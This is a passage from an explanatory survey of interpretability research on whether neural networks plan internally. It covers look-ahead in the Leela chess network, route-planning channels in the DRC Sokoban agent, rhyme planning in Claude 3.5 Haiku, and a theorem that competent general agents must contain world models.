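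Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. In the example, the researchers would block the information leaving h4 through the rook heads, so the network couldn't use them to compute what a rook on h4 would attack. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

Given the first move's landing square, a simple probe on Leela predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

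Together, these results are strong evidence that the network uses information about a future move to choose its current one, at least in these puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle. They didn't test whether the network compares different lines, which they would call search, and they don't have a full account of how the look-ahead works.

The puzzles are also unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the first two moves land on the same square, often because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. In the other puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker, and the single weight mattered less than the head's other weights combined. The results are therefore better evidence about sacrifices than about chess as a whole.

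### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines how far ahead the same network looks. Probes detected information about the fifth and seventh moves of a line. These counts include the opponent's moves, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth. The probes were less accurate for later moves, and their accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than for a random network.

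Patching the fifth move's landing square also affected the choice of the first move. The effect was strong when the third and fourth moves landed on the same square and the fifth landed elsewhere, but it almost disappeared when the fourth and fifth moves landed on the same square. Similar patterns held for the third and seventh moves, so the network may reuse one mechanism at several distances.

The network also relies on different attention heads for different tactics. The head identified by Jenner and colleagues matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while another is more active in lines that don't. A general look-ahead procedure would have less need for this distinction, so some of the behaviour may come from specialised patterns.

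Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, each of which the network chose with a probability of about one half. Damaging the network's information about the third move of one line often made it more likely to start the other line. This suggests that the network holds competing information about both lines. But two learned patterns could compete in this way without the network evaluating where either line leads, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

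### Calculation or patterns?

The blogger p.b. (2024) argues in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that patterns covering several moves could explain all of Jenner and colleagues' results. For example, a network might learn that a certain knight sacrifice works when a rook can later reach a particular square. It would then need information about the rook's future square, which probes and patching would find, but it would have no general method for trying out moves.

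A general method should still work in unfamiliar positions, where learned patterns are less useful. The post therefore tests Leela's network on composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games and are designed to be hard to guess. Filtering left 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move, and the network chose that move in just over half of them.

The network solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones, although longer ones should be harder for a program that calculates. If the network had found a checkmate, its estimate of White's chance of winning should have been close to 100%. The estimate was about 40% in the checkmates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30% in those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to zero even though the network had picked the winning move.

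A co-author of the Leela paper replied that the problems were probably too hard. The network might choose the right first move because it looks natural, without finding the tactic behind it. Jenner and colleagues had tried to avoid this by discarding puzzles that a weak network could guess. But p.b. pointed out that filtering the composed problems the same way would invite the objection that they had been chosen to make networks look bad.

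The two sides are closer than the post's title suggests. The post accepts that the network may look ahead occasionally, and the paper's author thinks it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. That seems the best reading of the evidence so far. The patching experiments are hard to explain unless future moves matter in some positions, but the composed problems suggest that whatever the network does with those moves doesn't generalise very far.

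They also discussed retraining the network on "help mates", in which both players cooperate to reach a checkmate. A general look-ahead method should adapt to these quickly. However, neither side expected the result to settle the question.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The evidence for internal planning is stronger in Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a network called DRC and trained it on Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one step to the next. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

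DRC behaves as if it plans. It rivals MuZero at Sokoban and performs better when given extra time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that giving it six extra steps to process the first screen before moving raised its success rate by 4.7%.

Such behaviour could still come from something other than planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

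To look for plans, they trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, yet it did far better than probes trained on the raw board.

Drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets as the network ran through its layers again. In some levels, an attractive but impossible route appeared first and a longer one replaced it. This is the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but it is weaker than the other evidence because it relies on selected examples.

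### Altering the plan

To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one, either for the agent or for a box. DRC normally takes the short route. They added numbers to its activations representing "never" on squares along the short route and a direction at the start of the longer one. The intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they made changes of a similar size using probes with random weights.

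| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers specified only the start of the longer route, so the network had to fill in the rest. In the examples they show, the plan the probes read also changed to match. The random probes sometimes did well too, though their results varied widely between probes, but on average the trained probes did much better in every layer.

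These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise intervention on standard hard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Changing the direction stored for a box changed the push as intended 49% of the time. Many failures came from trying to cause pushes that would obviously leave the box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate rose to 82.5%.

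Changing the direction stored for the agent worked only 7% of the time, so the plan is mainly about the boxes. When the interventions stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

DRC sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step costs it 0.1 points. Its plans were worse than usual when it started a circle and improved faster while it walked. Giving it six extra steps of processing at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, those versions replaced many of the circles with standing still. Training had apparently taught the network to wait until its plan was good enough before acting on it.

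A network can plan in this sense without searching. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign that DRC stores several plans at once or gives each a value, but they have low confidence in this result because the network might evaluate plans in a form their probes couldn't read.

### Finding the model in the weights

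*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out part of the algorithm from the network's weights. DRC's hidden state is 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out like the board. In 59 of them, the numbers represent parts of routes. For example, a high number at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right.

Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of them cut it by 41.3%, while erasing the network's other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%.

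The weights that connect the route channels extend a route by one square in the correct direction. They therefore encode where a push takes a box, which is part of a model of the game. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the channels. The same weights carry these numbers back along the route, erasing its last few steps and letting another route grow. If two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

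The researchers used this knowledge to change the network's abilities by hand. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40×40 board, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. They also found route channels and route-extending weights in four other networks they had trained separately.

The DRC results are some of the clearest evidence that model-free training can produce both a model and a planner. "Model-free" describes how DRC was trained, and the trained network can still contain a model. Its planner is quite unlike MCTS because it extends and prunes routes on the board instead of simulating one future after another.

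The evidence for language models is more limited. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it. When researchers suppressed that word or substituted another, the model wrote a different line. The study shows planning within a single line of verse, but not over a long task.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

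Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, took a different approach. They asked whether any agent could be good at a wide range of goals without learning a model, and proved that it couldn't under certain assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
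- The agent sees the whole state, takes a goal as an input and never chooses at random.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Their proof gives a method for extracting the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an observer wants to know P, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The observer picks a number of tries, m, and a threshold, k, and offers the agent two ways to succeed:

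1. Start with action a. Then take action a in state s a total of m times, and reach s′ on at most k of those tries.
2. Start with a different action, b. Then make the same m tries, and reach s′ on more than k of them.

The agent's first action reveals which option it is aiming for, and a competent agent picks the one more likely to succeed. The observer repeats the question with higher values of k until the agent switches from b to a. If it switches at k⋆, the estimate of P is (k⋆ − ½) / m.

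Suppose P is 0.3 and m is 10. The chance of reaching s′ at most twice is 38%, and the chance of reaching it at most three times is 65%. A perfect agent therefore switches at k = 3, giving an estimate of 0.25. With 100 tries, it switches at k = 30, giving 0.295. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose an option only half as likely to succeed as the other. With 10 tries, it could then switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, giving an estimate from 0.15 to 0.35.

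In general, with P̂ as the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Making m tries requires a goal of depth 2m + 1. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 0.20 at depth 21 and 0.065 at depth 201. Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it achieves this minimum on deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the limit for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about that event.

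The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step, because they need to know only which action is best. If one door leads to the goal 60% of the time and another 50%, the agent should choose the first. It should make the same choice if the chances are 6% and 5%, so its choice doesn't reveal the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one-step agent's choices put no limit on any single probability, using the case in which all actions have the same effects and every choice is therefore equally good. Longer goals avoid this problem because they let the observer compare P with many different thresholds.

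The result fits the earlier one on value equivalence, where a model that works for enough policies and value functions must be the true one. It is also consistent with the proof that behaviour alone can't identify an agent's objective, because here the observer chooses the goals and assumes the agent is competent at them, so only the model is unknown.

### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience, the average error was 0.17 with goals of depth 10. For agents with 10,000 steps, it was 0.03 with goals of depth 200. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't strictly apply, but the method still worked. However, these agents planned with an explicit model, so the experiment tests the extraction method, not whether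 model-free training produces models.

Work from 2026 relaxes some of the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent only partly observes. He also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem requires. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) takes into account that real agents are better at some goals than at others, and examines how accurate an agent's model of a particular transition must be, given how well the agent does on goals that involve it.

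The theorem doesn't apply to Leela or DRC. Each was trained for a single objective, and neither chess nor Sokoban lets a player get from any position to any other, since a captured piece doesn't come back and a box pushed into a corner stays there. The evidence that these networks contain models comes from the experiments on their activations and weights. An assistant that follows many kinds of instructions is closer to the agents in the theorem, although the real world is much messier than the environments the theorem assumes.

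Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the model is stored separately or that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table could list a good action for every goal and every history. An observer could extract the probabilities from those actions by the method above, even though no entry contains a probability and looking up an action involves no prediction. A builder who wants to replace an agent's model therefore can't assume that it is a distinct part. Finding such a part takes interventions like those on DRC, where changing the stored route changed what the agent did.

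The extraction method can also miss a world model that an agent has. An agent that predicts well but plans badly will fail at the goals the method relies on, though a probe might still find its predictions.
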